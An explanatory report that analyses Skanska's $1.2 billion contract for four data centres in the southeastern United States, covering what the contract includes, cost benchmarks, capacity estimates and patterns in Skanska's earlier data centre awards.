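# Skanska's $1.2 billion order to build four data centres in the United States

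## What Skanska announced in August 2026

On 20 August 2026, the Swedish construction company Skanska announced a $1.2 billion contract to build four data centres in the southeastern United States. The buyer is an existing client, which Skanska did not name.

Skanska put the value of the contract at $1.2 billion, about 11.2 billion Swedish kronor (SEK), and the combined size of the four buildings at about 75,000 square metres (808,000 square feet). The job consists of the shell, meaning the structure, roof and outer walls, and the interior fit-out, the work that makes the inside usable. The fit-out includes technical spaces, support areas and office functions. Construction was to begin in the third quarter of 2026, and Skanska expected to complete it in the third quarter of 2028. The company would include the contract in its US order bookings, the total value of contracts won in a period,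 for the third quarter of 2026.

Skanska (2026) published the same text in Swedish, which describes the shell a little more exactly as *stomme och klimatskal*, the frame and weatherproof exterior.

Press reports have put the contract at both $1.2 billion and $1.19 billion. The one percent difference comes from currency conversion and is insignificant for figures this round. Skanska stated the price in dollars and added an approximate value of SEK 11.2 billion. Reuters, in *Skanska to build four US data centres for $1.2 billion* (2026), converted the kronor value back at 9.4378 kronor to the dollar, which gives $1.19 billion.

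The four buildings average 18,750 square metres of floor area, though Skanska did not say that they are alike. A week earlier, Skanska (2026) had announced a single data centre in Virginia for $238 million. That building is somewhat larger than the average of the four, at 22,000 square metres, and has five data halls, the rooms that hold the racks of computers. The southeastern order is worth five times as much as the Virginia one and is the largest single data centre order the company has announced, according to The Next Web's *Skanska takes a $1.2bn order to build four US data centres*. Skanska named the months in which work in Virginia would start and end but gave only quarters for the four buildings, so their construction could take anywhere from 21 to about 25 months.

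### The builder

Rudolf Fredrik Berg founded Skanska in Malmö, Sweden, in 1887. The group now works in selected markets in the Nordic countries, the rest of Europe and the United States. In the stock exchange version of the release, Skanska (2026) reported 2025 revenue of SEK 179 billion and about 25,900 employees. The American arm is based in New York and has 28 offices and 6,500 employees, according to Skanska's *About us* page.

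Skanska builds for clients, who pay it under contract, and also develops property of its own. It puts its own capital into these homes and offices and gets it back when it sells them; in the fourth quarter of 2025 it sold eight commercial projects. In Skanska's *Year-end report, January–December 2025* (2026), construction makes up 92 percent of revenue, and residential and commercial development about 4 percent each. The company also keeps seven office properties to rent out, which bring in very little by comparison.

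The data centre order belongs to Skanska's construction business. The release refers to order bookings, which Skanska reports for that business. Skanska will build the four data centres for a client and will neither own nor run them. The company has done this kind of work before. When chief executive Anders Danielsson presented the 2025 results in February 2026, he listed a large volume of American data centre projects among the fourth quarter's successes.

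### What is inside a data centre

The data hall holds the computers, and the rest of the building supports it. The computers sit in racks, tall metal frames that each hold many machines. Skanska announced a $228 million American contract, booked in the fourth quarter of 2025, for a project with electrical rooms, mechanical rooms, a loading dock, offices, storage and high-ceilinged areas for data halls.

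The electrical rooms contain the equipment that takes in power from the grid, lowers its voltage and distributes it to the racks, usually with batteries to bridge an outage. The mechanical rooms contain pumps and other cooling machinery. Computers turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so a hall that draws twice the power needs roughly twice the cooling. New computers arrive through the loading dock throughout the building's life, because they wear out or go out of date long before the building does.

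The "technical spaces" in Skanska's release of 20 August presumably include the data halls and the electrical and mechanical rooms, since a data centre needs all of these. The release does not use the term "data hall", and Skanska did not define "technical spaces" or give a number of halls.

### Who does what

A data centre usually involves a client, a developer, a builder, a power utility and sometimes a tenant, and one company may fill several of these roles.

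The client signs the building contract and pays the builder. The developer finds the land, obtains the permits, arranges a power supply and commissions the building to use, lease out or sell. The builder hires and coordinates the trades, from steel erectors to electricians, and hands over the finished building. The power utility connects the site to the grid and delivers electricity. A tenant leases the building or some of its halls and usually brings its own computers.

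The only known parties to Skanska's order are Skanska, as the builder, and an existing client. The client could be a technology company that wants data centres for its own services. It could then also be the developer and user, and there would be no tenant. Or the client could be a property company that develops the data centres and leases them to another company. The Next Web wrote that Skanska had not named the tenant, but nothing in the release shows that there is one.

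The division of work between builder and client also varies by contract. When Skanska (2026) announced a data centre near Prague on 24 August, it described the job as complete construction plus "non-IT technologies", which leaves the computers to the client. The Virginia contract includes site work and underground utilities on the client's land, but getting power to that land is a separate task. The Next Web pointed out that the client is typically responsible for power, water and the grid connection, and that finished buildings elsewhere have stalled because one of these was missing. Skanska could therefore deliver all four buildings on time in 2028 and the client could still be unable to operate them. The release does not mention power or water supply, so it gives no way to judge how likely that is.

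### What Skanska left out

Skanska described the client as an "existing client" but did not name it. The client may not be a technology company, and its earlier job with Skanska may not have been a data centre. Without the name, nobody outside the deal can tell whether the client plans to occupy the buildings or lease them out, and therefore whether a tenant exists. The use of the buildings is also unknown. Data centres run payroll systems, video services, scientific simulations and AI models, and Skanska mentioned none of these.

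Skanska did not name a state either. It gave the location as "the southeast region of the USA", which has no fixed border, and people disagree about whether it includes Virginia. The company also did not say whether the four buildings will share one site. The Next Web reasonably considered that a meaningful omission in a project of this size. Buildings on one site can share a workforce, a set of permits and a grid connection. If they are in different counties, each will need most of these separately, but a delay at one need not hold up the others.

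Skanska gave the floor area of the data centres but not their electric capacity, so any capacity figure for the order is an estimate. The industry usually states capacity in megawatts (MW), a unit of electric power; 1,000 MW is one gigawatt (GW). Capacity is more informative than floor area because two halls of the same size can hold very different amounts of computing, depending on how much power and cooling the racks receive.

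In the release, Skanska gave the order's total value but no contract terms. It did not say what type of contract it signed, so the $1.2 billion may be a firm price or something closer to a budget. Under a fixed price, the builder bears the loss if labour or materials cost more than it planned. If the client instead repays the builder's costs and adds a fee, the client carries most of that risk, and the final sum can change. Skanska also gave no profit margin for the job. Its construction business had an operating margin of 4.1 percent in 2025, but that is an average over thousands of different jobs, from roads to hospitals, and a poor guide to any one of them.

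Skanska discloses more about some of its data centres than others. For an expansion in Espoo, next to Helsinki, booked in the second quarter of 2026, it named the client, the data centre company atNorth, and gave the number of storeys and the gross electric capacity. On 26 August Skanska (2026) announced another Finnish job and called the client only "a technology company". The releases differ as follows.

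| Skanska's announcement | Client | Place | Data halls or electric capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expansion, booked in the second quarter of 2026 | atNorth | Espoo, Finland | Capacity given |
| One data centre, 13 August 2026 | Existing client, no name | Virginia | Five data halls |
| Four data centres, 20 August 2026 | Existing client, no name | Southeastern USA | Neither |
| One data centre, 24 August 2026 | CRA Prague Gateway DC | Outskirts of Prague | Neither |
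| One data centre, 26 August 2026 | "A technology company" | Finland | Neither |

The largest of these contracts is thus among those Skanska has described in the least detail. Because its announcements vary so much in detail, the most likely explanation is that each client decides how much Skanska may publish, though the company has not given that reason here.

The August announcement most closely resembles an earlier Skanska release about a $191 million contract for one American data centre, booked in the first quarter of 2026. Both releases describe the customer as an existing client, omit the state, and list the same "technical spaces, support areas, and office functions". The same client may have placed both orders, but the similar wording is weak evidence because a press office could reuse it for any customer.

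### The news coverage

Skanska sent out the release at 07:30 Swedish time, and the first news reports added little to it. About half an hour later, the business site Dagens PS ran a short item from the Swedish news agency TT Nyhetsbyrån, *Skanska bygger datacenter för 11 miljarder* (2026), which gave the order's value, the number of buildings, the region and the completion date. Reuters also gave the size and scope, and noted that Skanska had not named the locations.

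American trade publications focused more on the wider data centre market. ConstructConnect, a supplier of construction data, reported in *Skanska to Build Four Southeast US Data Centers Under $1.2B Contract* that data centre construction spending was $22.3 billion in June 2026, the second-highest month in its records. CoStar News, in *Construction firm Skanska lands $1.2 billion contract for Southeast data centers* (2026), mentioned growing opposition to data centres from residents and governments, but reported that analysts thought projects were still moving quickly through planning and financing.

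*Skanska wins contract to build four US data centers*, an article in BIC Magazine, told contractors who might hope for a share of the work that this was signed backlog, not speculative capacity. Backlog is work that a builder has won but not yet carried out. The distinction is fair, because many data centres in the news are still plans, and ConstructConnect warned in the same article that projects at that stage may never break ground. Skanska's four buildings have a client, a price and a builder under contract, though few details about the client are public.

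## What the contract pays for and what it leaves out

Skanska's one-sentence description of the work "includes" the shell and the interior fit-out, so the contract may also cover work the company did not list. A working data centre has many other parts, including the most expensive ones. The table lists the parts of a building roughly from the ground up.

| Part | Purpose | In Skanska's release? |
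|---|---|---|
| Site work | Levels the ground and adds roads, drains and buried pipes | No mention |
| Foundations | Carry the weight of the building | No mention, but the shell cannot stand without them |
| Shell | Holds up the building and keeps out the weather | Yes |
| Data halls | Hold the racks of computers | Probably, as "technical spaces" |
| Substation | Takes high-voltage power from the grid and lowers the voltage | No mention |
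| Transformers | Lower the voltage again, to a level the equipment can use | No mention |
| Switchgear | Directs power between circuits and cuts off faulty ones | No mention |
| Batteries | Keep the computers running until the generators start | No mention |
| Backup generators | Supply power during a longer outage | No mention |
| Cooling | Carries the computers' heat out of the building | No mention |
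| Controls | Monitor and adjust the power and cooling | No mention |
| Offices | Give the staff a place to work | Yes |
| Testing | Checks that all the systems work together | No mention |
| Servers and chips | Do the computing | No mention |

The fit-out of "technical spaces" could mean that Skanska is supplying everything an electrical room needs, including the switchgear and batteries. It could also mean that Skanska is building the room, with its floors, wiring and pipes, and installing equipment that the client has bought. The difference between the two could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

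The announcement doesn't mention site work, but little can be concluded from that. The Virginia contract includes it, so the client here may have hired another company to prepare the land, or a press officer may have left it out of a very short text.

Testing affects what Skanska means by completion in the third quarter of 2028. An office building usually counts as complete once the owner can move in. In Gravel2Gavel's *A Customized Approach to Data Center Construction*, lawyers at the firm Pillsbury argue that this standard is too low for a data centre and recommend that the contract define completion as the point when power, cooling, controls and network connections work together under a realistic load. They say the tests should include simulated failures to check that the backup systems take over. Owners often take over parts of a data centre before the final tests, so Skanska's client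 might start using one of the four buildings before the last is ready.

### What the parts cost

The machinery in a data centre costs far more than the building around it. *Data centre construction cost trends*, by the construction consultancy Turner & Townsend, splits the average cost of American data centres into four categories, with separate figures for air-cooled and liquid-cooled buildings. Liquid removes heat more effectively and suits racks that draw a lot of power. The dollar amounts below apply the report's percentages to $1.2 billion to show what Skanska's contract would pay for if it covered all four categories in full.

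| Category | Air-cooled | Amount | Liquid-cooled | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builder's fees and the cost of running the site | 10% | $120 million | 10% | $120 million |
| Shell and architectural work | 14% | $168 million | 9% | $108 million |
| Mechanical work and equipment, mainly cooling | 22% | $264 million | 33% | $396 million |
| Electrical work and equipment | 54% | $648 million | 48% | $576 million |

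Other cost guides divide the money differently. Linesight (2026), another construction consultancy, puts mechanical, electrical and plumbing systems at 30 to 50 percent of the cost of a very large data centre, compared with 76 to 81 percent for the mechanical and electrical categories above. The property company Cushman & Wakefield counts the whole development, including land. Its 2026 guide attributes 21 percent of the cost to power infrastructure, 17 percent to the core, shell and site work, 16 percent to contingencies and 7 percent to land, according to CRE Daily's *Data Center Construction Costs Jump 21% Since 2024*. The electrical share is therefore uncertain, but Turner & Townsend and Cushman & Wakefield agree that the shell, which Skanska described most clearly, is a small part of the total.

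A builder's price includes contingencies, which are money set aside for surprises. Paul Barry, Turner & Townsend's head of data centres in North America, says contractors are adding financial protections to their prices (International Business Times, *US Data Center Construction Costs Surge 13%*, 2026). Some of Skanska's $1.2 billion may therefore pay for problems that never occur.

Cooling is taking up a growing part of the budget. Skanska's finance chief, Jonas Rickberg, told Construction Dive in November 2025 that data centre customers wanted a little more cooling capacity and that the company was adapting. He gave no figures and was talking about customers in general, nine months before Skanska announced this order.

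Turner & Townsend found in its cost guide that a liquid-cooled data centre in the United States costs 7 to 10 percent more than an air-cooled one of similar computing capacity. Based on the percentages in the table, for every $100 an air-cooled building would cost, liquid cooling raises the cost of mechanical work from $22 to about $36. Electrical work falls slightly, from $54 to about $52. The shell also becomes cheaper, at about $10 instead of $14, probably because denser racks need less floor space.

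### Client-supplied equipment

Many data centre owners order large machines, such as generators, directly from the manufacturers and pay the builder only to install them. The industry calls this equipment "owner-furnished, contractor-installed". The building contract then does not include the price of the machines.

*What is owner-furnished contractor-installed procurement?* (Ramnauth, 2026) describes how this works. While the building is still in design, the project team decides which equipment the client should buy. The client chooses a manufacturer, negotiates the price and oversees production, while the builder plans the construction around the expected delivery. Once the equipment reaches the site, the builder installs it, connects it to the other systems and tests it.

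A client that buys its own equipment can save time, because generators, switchgear and cooling machinery take months to make and it can order them before hiring a builder. It also avoids the builder's mark-up, and if it owns several data centres it can get volume discounts and use the same spare parts at all of them. In return, the client takes on risks that the builder would otherwise carry. If a generator arrives late or does not fit the design, the builder may be entitled to more time or money. Ramnauth, who manages costs on such projects for Turner & Townsend, warns that the paperwork can also reduce the savings.

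The builder still charges for receiving, storing and installing the client's equipment, as lawyers explain in National Law Review's *Before the First Shovel* (2026). Some builders have also asked for a separate fee, based on the equipment's value, to cover the risk of handling it. The lawyers report that such fees are becoming less common because the project's insurance usually covers that risk. These lawyers advise data centre owners, so builders may see the matter differently.

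Whoever buys the equipment also bears the risk of price changes. Between December 2021 and early 2026, prices rose 60 percent for switchgear, 33 percent for generators and motors, 32 percent for cooling equipment and 29 percent for transformers, according to the Cushman & Wakefield guide that CRE Daily summarised.

Contract values are hard to compare when some clients buy equipment themselves. Suppose two identical data centres each cost $300 million to build and equip. At the first, the builder buys everything and announces a $300 million contract. At the second, the client buys $120 million worth of generators, switchgear and cooling machinery, and the builder announces a contract of about $180 million. A reader who knew only the contract values would think the second building was much smaller or simpler.

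Skanska did not say who buys the equipment for the four data centres. The Pillsbury lawyers write in Gravel2Gavel that hyperscalers, the few companies with the largest computing operations, such as Amazon and Microsoft, often choose the equipment and vendors themselves. Skanska's client may not be a hyperscaler, but any client that orders four data centres at once has good reason to buy in bulk, so the $1.2 billion may well exclude some of the machinery.

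### The price per square foot

The $1.2 billion order covers 808,000 square feet, at about $1,485 per square foot, or $16,000 per square metre. The four buildings average 202,000 square feet and about $300 million each.

Skanska's price per square foot is about 2.6 times the median construction cost of American data centres in 2026 and 1.7 times the average. ConstructConnect put the median at $570 and the average at $859. But Skanska's buildings have, on average, less than a third of the floor area of ConstructConnect's average data centre, which had nearly 700,000 square feet in the second quarter of 2026.

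The high price suggests that the contract includes a lot of electrical and mechanical work. By Turner & Townsend's percentages, the shell and architectural work of a $1.2 billion project would cost at most $168 million, or about $208 per square foot. A contract for little more than the shell could hardly cost seven times that much. But the price does not show whether Skanska or the client buys the equipment, because the wiring, pipes and installation could be expensive on their own if the racks will draw a lot of power.

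The number of storeys may also affect the cost. JLL's *2026 average data center construction costs in the largest global markets* adds 20 percent to construction costs for multistorey data centres in the Americas. Skanska did not say how many storeys the four buildings will have.

### An estimate of the capacity

Because electrical and cooling equipment make up so much of the cost, builders and investors usually compare data centres by price per megawatt and not by floor area. The same measure gives a rough estimate of the capacity that Skanska did not disclose:

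capacity = contract value / cost per MW

At an assumed $12 million per MW, $1.2 billion would pay for 100 MW, or an average of 25 MW per data centre. This estimate depends on the assumed cost and on whether the contract covers everything included in it.

Turner & Townsend's 2026 index puts the North American average at $12.06 per watt, according to CairoScene's *Middle East Ranked Cheapest Region to Build Data Centres* (2026). That equals $12.06 million per MW, almost exactly the figure in the example. JLL's *2026 Global Data Center Market Outlook* forecasts a global average of $11.3 million per MW for 2026. CBRE's *Midyear Outlook* (2026) gives $14 million to $16 million per MW for the most demanding buildings. CBRE, a property company like JLL, owns most of Turner & Townsend, so CBRE's and Turner & Townsend's figures may not be fully independent. Cushman & Wakefield's range for the United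 States and Canada is much wider.

| Cost guide | Cost per MW | Capacity for $1.2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Turner & Townsend, North American average, from CairoScene | $12.06 million | 100 MW |
| JLL, global average | $11.3 million | 106 MW |
| CBRE, most demanding buildings | $14–16 million | 75–86 MW |
| Cushman & Wakefield, US and Canada, from CRE Daily | $8.9–23.3 million | 52–135 MW |

Local prices suggest a slightly higher capacity. In the Southeast, Turner & Townsend's 2025 index put costs at $9.9 million per MW in Atlanta and $9.5 million in Charlotte, North Carolina. American costs rose 13 percent over the next year, according to an International Business Times report on the 2026 index. If both cities followed the national trend, a megawatt now costs about $11.2 million in Atlanta and $10.7 million in Charlotte, and $1.2 billion would pay for 107 to 112 MW.

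The guides' figures cover slightly different items. According to Turner & Townsend's *Methodology*, its 2025 figures include the shell, the fit-out, the mechanical and electrical equipment, and the builder's margin and contingency. They exclude land, site work, utility work, professional fees and computers. Cushman & Wakefield includes land, which a building contract like Skanska's normally would not. JLL's $11.3 million must include most of the power and cooling equipment, even though JLL calls it the cost of the "shell and core", which sounds like an empty building. The figure is close to Turner & Townsend's full cost and many times what the shell alone would cost, and JLL adds 10 percent for liquid cooling.

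The guides also assume a standard design. Turner & Townsend's 2026 index uses a 60 MW data centre, according to Technical Review Middle East's *Middle East ranked most cost-competitive for data centre builds*, and JLL uses a 50 MW building for a single tenant. Skanska's buildings would average 25 MW on the estimate above. Smaller buildings can cost more per megawatt because the client spreads fixed costs over less capacity. This would lower the capacity estimate a little.

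Client-supplied equipment has a much larger effect. If the client buys the generators and switchgear itself, Skanska's contract covers only part of the cost of each megawatt, and the same $1.2 billion goes further:

capacity = contract value / (cost per MW × share of the cost that the contract covers)

No cost guide cited here gives a separate share for generators and switchgear. If they made up 21 percent of the cost, Cushman & Wakefield's figure for all power infrastructure, leaving them out would reduce what the contract covers to $9.5 million of every $12 million and raise the estimate from 100 MW to about 127 MW. Leaving out all the electrical costs of an air-cooled building, 54 percent of the total on Turner & Townsend's figures, would raise it to about 217 MW. That is too high if the client supplied only electrical equipment, because Skanska would still be paid for wiring and installation.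 If the client also bought the cooling machinery, the estimate could approach or exceed 217 MW.

Floor area provides a way to check the simple estimate without relying on price. Turner & Townsend mentions a Digital Realty data centre campus in west Charlotte with 400 MW and three million square feet. At the same power per square foot, Skanska's four buildings would have a capacity of about 108 MW. This is close to the simple estimate, although one campus is a small sample.

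Around 100 MW is therefore a reasonable estimate of the capacity if Skanska buys most of the equipment, but 150 or even 200 MW is possible if the client buys much of it.

### Two contracts with named clients

Skanska has built or agreed to build data centres for European clients that publish more about their sites. Two of these projects have public power figures, so the formula can be tried on them.

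In Espoo, Finland, Skanska is extending the FIN02 data centre for atNorth. The contract is worth EUR 100 million (about SEK 1.1 billion) and includes the fit-out of a new five-storey building of 11,200 square metres. Skanska had already agreed separately to build the core and shell, so the EUR 100 million is probably for the fit-out alone. That comes to about SEK 98,000 per square metre, compared with SEK 149,000 for the American order, which includes the shell.

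Skanska gave the gross capacity as 45 MW "across the whole facility", so the figure includes the existing data centre. atNorth's *Data Center Brochure* lists 11.2 MW for the first phase of that site. The expansion can therefore add at most about 34 MW, and less if atNorth had already enlarged the existing data centre beyond its first phase.

The Czech client is a subsidiary of České Radiokomunikace (CRA), which already runs eight data centres. Skanska will build Prague Gateway DC for CZK 2.1 billion, about SEK 930 million. The contract covers construction and "non-IT technologies", which would normally mean power and cooling systems. The first phase consists of site infrastructure, foundations and a precast concrete skeleton. CRA (2025) describes the planned data centre as having twelve data halls, more than 2,000 racks and a 26 MW power supply.

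| | Espoo | Prague |
|---|---|---|
| Contract value, at the exchange rate in the US release | About $118 million | About $100 million |
| Scope | Fit-out; core and shell agreed earlier | Construction and non-IT technologies |
| Published power figure | 45 MW gross for the whole site | 26 MW supply |
| Capacity according to the formula, at $12 million per MW | 10 MW | 8 MW |

The formula gives less than a third of the published figure in Prague, and less than a third of the most that the expansion could add in Espoo. Part of the gap arises because Turner & Townsend's cost per watt is based on the power available to the computers, while gross capacity and power supply also cover cooling and everything else in the building. A client may also arrange more power than it plans to use at first.

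These differences probably do not explain the whole gap. Low local prices cannot explain it in Espoo either, because Nordic cities are among the more expensive places to build. Turner & Townsend's 2025 figure for Oslo was $12.4 per watt. In Espoo, either the older part of the site has grown well beyond its first phase or atNorth is buying much of the equipment itself. The Prague price is harder to explain because the contract explicitly covers non-IT technologies. CRA may be supplying some of the machines for Skanska to install, or the contract may equip only some of the halls.

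This suggests that 100 MW is more likely to be too low than too high for the American order. If the Espoo expansion really adds 34 MW, it will have about 3 kilowatts per square metre, twice as much as the Charlotte campus. At that density, Skanska's four American buildings would have a capacity of about 225 MW. The American contract also costs more per square metre than the Espoo one, which could be due to denser power, more equipment in the contract, or just the cost of the shell and higher American prices.

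Data centre contracts can cover very different work. On 26 August, Skanska announced a EUR 77 million contract with an unnamed technology company, and the only work it mentioned was core and shell construction. The value is not far below that of the Espoo contract, but the Espoo contract is for work inside the building, so adding the two together would mix different kinds of work.

### The computers

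The $1.2 billion almost certainly does not include the servers and chips. Turner & Townsend, JLL and Cushman & Wakefield all leave computing equipment out of their construction cost figures, and Skanska's contract in Prague covers only non-IT technologies. The price also makes it very unlikely that the equipment is included, because the computers can cost more than the building.

JLL estimates that tenants can spend as much as $25 million per MW on the technical fit-out for AI, mainly chips, servers and the network that connects them. At that rate, the fit-out would cost $2.5 billion for a 100 MW site, about twice the value of Skanska's contract, and $5 billion for a 200 MW site.

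The four buildings may not run AI, so $25 million per MW is an upper figure. JLL also expects the world to add roughly 100 GW of data centres of all kinds between 2026 and 2030, and tenants to spend $1 trillion to $2 trillion equipping them. That averages $10 million to $20 million per MW, or $1 billion to $2 billion for 100 MW. At that rate, whoever equips the four data centres will spend about as much as the client is paying Skanska, and possibly much more.

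## How the client buys: repeat contracts and a withheld name

Skanska's American clients often buy a data centre through several contracts. They sign a small contract to start work, add a larger one some months later, and sometimes leave part of the interior for later. The table lists twelve American data centre contracts Skanska announced between late November 2025 and late November 2026. "Addition" marks those Skanska described as additional or supplemental.

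| Announced | Value | State | Floor area | Period of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 November 2025 | $256 million | – | – | Q1 2026 to Q3 2027 |
| 4 December 2025 | $263 million | – | – | Q1 2026 to Q3 2027 |
| 9 December 2025 | $105 million (addition) | Virginia | 22,800 sq m | Under way, to Q1 2027 |
| 9 December 2025 | $58 million (addition) | Virginia | 22,800 sq m | Under way, to Q1 2027 |
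| 2 January 2026 | $228 million (addition) | – | – | Q4 2025 to 2027 |
| 10 March 2026 | $191 million | – | – | Q1 2026 to Q3 2027 |
| 9 April 2026 | $75 million | Georgia | 22,700 sq m | March 2026 to Q1 2028 |
| 23 June 2026 | $255 million (addition) | Georgia | 22,700 sq m | March 2026 to Q1 2028 |
| 3 July 2026 | $94 million | Virginia | 19,500 sq m | October 2026 to May 2028 |
| 13 August 2026 | $238 million (addition) | Virginia | 22,000 sq m | August 2026 to May 2028 |
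| 20 August 2026 | $1.2 billion | "Southeast region" | 75,000 sq m, four buildings | Q3 2026 to Q3 2028 |
| 26 November 2026 | $275 million (addition) | Georgia | – | – |

Together these contracts are worth about $3.24 billion, and the southeastern order accounts for 37 percent of that.

### How a staged award works

A staged award is a building job that the client and the builder sign in several contracts, usually a small first one and larger additions. The data centre in Georgia that Skanska began in March 2026 is a good example. In April, Skanska (2026) announced a $75 million contract for a building of 244,090 square feet with five data halls, an administration space, site work and underground utilities. Eleven weeks later Skanska (2026) announced a "supplemental contract" for $255 million. The number of halls and the dates were the same, and the floor area differed only by rounding,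 so this is almost certainly the same building. Its price is the sum of the two contracts:

$75 million + $255 million = $330 million

$330 million / 244,090 square feet = about $1,352 per square foot

In April, dividing the contract's value by the building's floor area would have given $307 per square foot. But Skanska had described the whole building, and the first contract paid for less than a quarter of it. Skanska had also called the deal "a contract" without indicating that a much larger one would follow.

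The $1.2 billion order is unlikely to be a first stage like Georgia's, even though Skanska used the same plain word for both. The four buildings already cost about $1,485 per square foot, 10 percent more than the Georgia building did after both of its contracts. The client may still add work or equipment, but probably not through a second contract three times the size of the first, like the one in Georgia.

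Skanska described the staged awards more openly in its announcement of 2 January 2026. The client had first awarded $39 million for early work, then added $228 million, bringing the total to $267 million. The first contract was 15 percent of that total.

Clients also order interior work in stages, by hall. On 9 December 2025, Skanska published two nearly identical releases half an hour apart. One announced $105 million for fitting out the remaining three halls of a Virginia data centre (Skanska, 2025), and the other announced $58 million for the remaining two (Skanska, 2025). Each hall measures 4,300 square metres, and each contract completes a data centre of 22,800 square metres. Because the number of remaining halls differs, these are probably two buildings of the same design. Construction Briefing's *Skanska signs trio of data center deals* also counts them as separate projects.

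One of them may be a building that Skanska started almost two years earlier. In March 2024, Skanska announced a $242 million data centre on a new Virginia campus, with about the same floor area but only three halls fitted out (Skanska, 2024). If the $58 million pays for the other two, the building cost $300 million in total, and the client will get its last two halls more than a year after the rest were due.

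The two December contracts work out at $35 million and $29 million per hall. Five halls at those rates would cost $145 million to $175 million, about half the price of the Georgia building. The halls may differ in size and equipment, but a client that leaves them unfinished can put off a large part of its spending. Prices per hall also vary widely. In October 2024, Skanska (2024) announced $80 million for four more halls at an existing Georgia site, or $20 million each.

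### What each side gains

Staging allows a client to start before it has settled everything. Levelling the land and burying pipes takes months and depends little on which cooling machines the building will use. Meanwhile the client can finish the design, order equipment and, if it plans to lease, look for tenants. It can then agree the main price from detailed drawings, which should leave the builder with fewer unknowns to charge for. If the client's plans change early on, it has committed to about $39 million of work rather than $267 million.

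The drawback for the client is a weaker bargaining position. When the large contract comes up, the builder already has people and machines on the site, and bringing in a competitor would take time. A client can limit the problem by agreeing on fees and hourly rates in the first contract.

That position is the main attraction for Skanska, which gets paid for the early work, learns what the ground is like and prices the rest with better information. But it has no guarantee of getting the rest, and it has to keep managers and subcontractors available in the meantime.

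Repeat business has similar advantages on a larger scale. In August 2024, Skanska (2024) announced a $203 million supplemental award for a Georgia data centre with five halls and a floor area of 244,090 square feet, the same as the building it began in 2026. The client was probably ordering the same design again. A builder that has used a design before knows where the difficulties are, and the client does not have to explain its requirements to a new firm.

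Skanska has organised itself around such customers. In September 2025 it merged its data centre and semiconductor work into one unit, Skanska Advanced Technology, which sends more than 285 specialists to projects around the country, according to Construction Digital's *How Skanska’s Data Centre Push is Boosting its Order Intake*. The unit expects owners to use more prefabricated parts, such as precast concrete shells and electrical rooms that arrive ready to connect. Such parts are most useful when a client orders the same building several times.

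### Which contracts belong together

On 26 November 2026, Skanska (2026) announced a $275 million "additional award" from an existing client for a new data centre in Georgia. The award is more likely to be for another building than a third contract for the one begun in March. A third contract would raise that building's total to $605 million, or about $2,479 per square foot, which is nearly twice the cost per square foot after two contracts and far more than that of the southeastern order. The award is close in value to the $255 million addition in June, so it may well be the large second stage of a job whose first contract was small.

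The two Virginia contracts of summer 2026 appear to cover one building in two stages. Skanska called the $94 million contract "initial" and the $238 million one "additional". In both cases the client is an existing one, the data centre is the second building on its campus, and the work ends in May 2028. The contracts add up to $332 million, almost the same as the Georgia building.

However, the building details do not match. The initial contract is for 19,500 square metres and four halls, starting in October, while the additional one is for 22,000 square metres and five halls, starting in August. The client may have added a hall and brought the work forward during the summer. If not, there are two campuses, each getting its second building.

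Trade reports disagree about which buildings share a site. Construction Digital describes the five-hall data centre as another structure on the same site, while The Next Web places the $94 million building on a different campus. Construction Digital's version is the hardest to reconcile with Skanska's wording, because two buildings cannot both be the second on one campus.

In another release, Skanska announced a $94 million contract for a single-storey data centre of 17,700 square metres in Virginia. The value in kronor, the booking quarter, the October start and the number of halls are the same as in the release for 19,500 square metres, which Realtid's *Skanska bygger datacenter i USA* (2026) reported on 3 July. Skanska probably described one contract twice and changed the details, although two separate contracts could match in all these ways. If the smaller area is correct, the building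 looks even less like the five-hall data centre and two campuses become more likely, but Skanska's announcements do not settle the question.

The release for the smaller area gives a capacity of 38.4 MW, or about 2.2 kilowatts per square metre. At the same density, the four southeastern buildings would have about 163 MW, which is within the range of 100 to 200 MW estimated earlier from costs. The contract for the smaller area is worth only $2.4 million per MW, about a fifth of the cost guides' figure for a complete data centre. Skanska listed "full electrical, mechanical, civil, telecom, and security systems" in the scope, so at that price either the client buys most of the expensive machines itself or a larger contract is still to come.

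### Is the southeastern order a record?

The Next Web called the order a record for Skanska's data centre work, though Skanska itself did not. The next largest contract in the table is worth $275 million, less than a quarter as much. The earlier ones are no larger, including the $242 million Virginia contract of 2024 and a $171 million data centre in Atlanta that Skanska (2023) announced in April 2023. The new order is the largest of these, though an older one could in theory be larger.

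Adding up staged contracts does not change the result. The three Georgia contracts of 2026 total $605 million, about half the value of the southeastern order, even if they cover two buildings.

The record is due to the number of buildings. The four cost an average of $300 million each, less than the $330 million building in Georgia, but their price per square foot is higher because they are smaller.

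The Next Web also argued that clients in the sector usually commission one building, then the next two while the first is still going up, whereas this client committed to four at once. This is correct as a description of the contracts, since none of the others in the table covers more than one building. If anything, The Next Web understates the contrast, because several clients did not commit to even one complete building in a single contract.

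But the client may have bought several data centres at about the same time before. In November 2025, Skanska (2025) announced a $256 million data centre. Nine days later Skanska (2025) announced another for $263 million, and in March 2026 a third for $191 million. All three have the same construction period, from the first quarter of 2026 to the third quarter of 2027. If one client placed all three orders, it spent $710 million in 15 weeks. Ordering four in August would then be a moderate increase, and the main change would be putting them all in one contract.

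For such a client, a single contract secures the builder's staff for two years and can give subcontractors a larger volume to bid on. The client gives up some of the freedom to wait that ordering in stages offers, but perhaps not all of it, because American building contracts often let the client stop the work for its own reasons and pay for what the builder has done so far. Skanska has not published the terms of this contract.

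### Clues to the client's identity

Skanska's American releases come in two main styles. The Georgia and Virginia releases usually name the state, give the number of data halls and mention site work or utilities. The other style omits the state and contains little more than the same sentence about shell and fit-out. Skanska used this style for the $191 million, $256 million, $263 million and $1.2 billion contracts.

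The shared wording is weak evidence by itself, but the press contacts make it somewhat stronger. Skanska listed the same contact for the three smaller contracts and the Georgia ones, so the difference in style probably does not come from two people writing differently. It listed someone else for the $1.2 billion order, yet the sentence stayed almost the same. This would be expected if a client had approved the wording and Skanska kept using it.

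The descriptions of the client are also consistent with a single buyer. Skanska did not call the buyer of the $256 million data centre an existing client, but it called the buyer of the next one a "repeat client" and the buyer of each of the last two an "existing client". This would fit a company that first hired Skanska in November 2025 and kept returning. It would also fit a company that had hired Skanska before, if the November announcement left that out.

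The contracts could also come from several clients, since the sentence reveals almost nothing about a building and would suit any customer that wants secrecy. Skanska gave no location or floor area for the three smaller contracts, so the buildings can't be compared physically. The simplest reading is that one client placed all four contracts, and this is perhaps more likely than not, but the evidence is thin.

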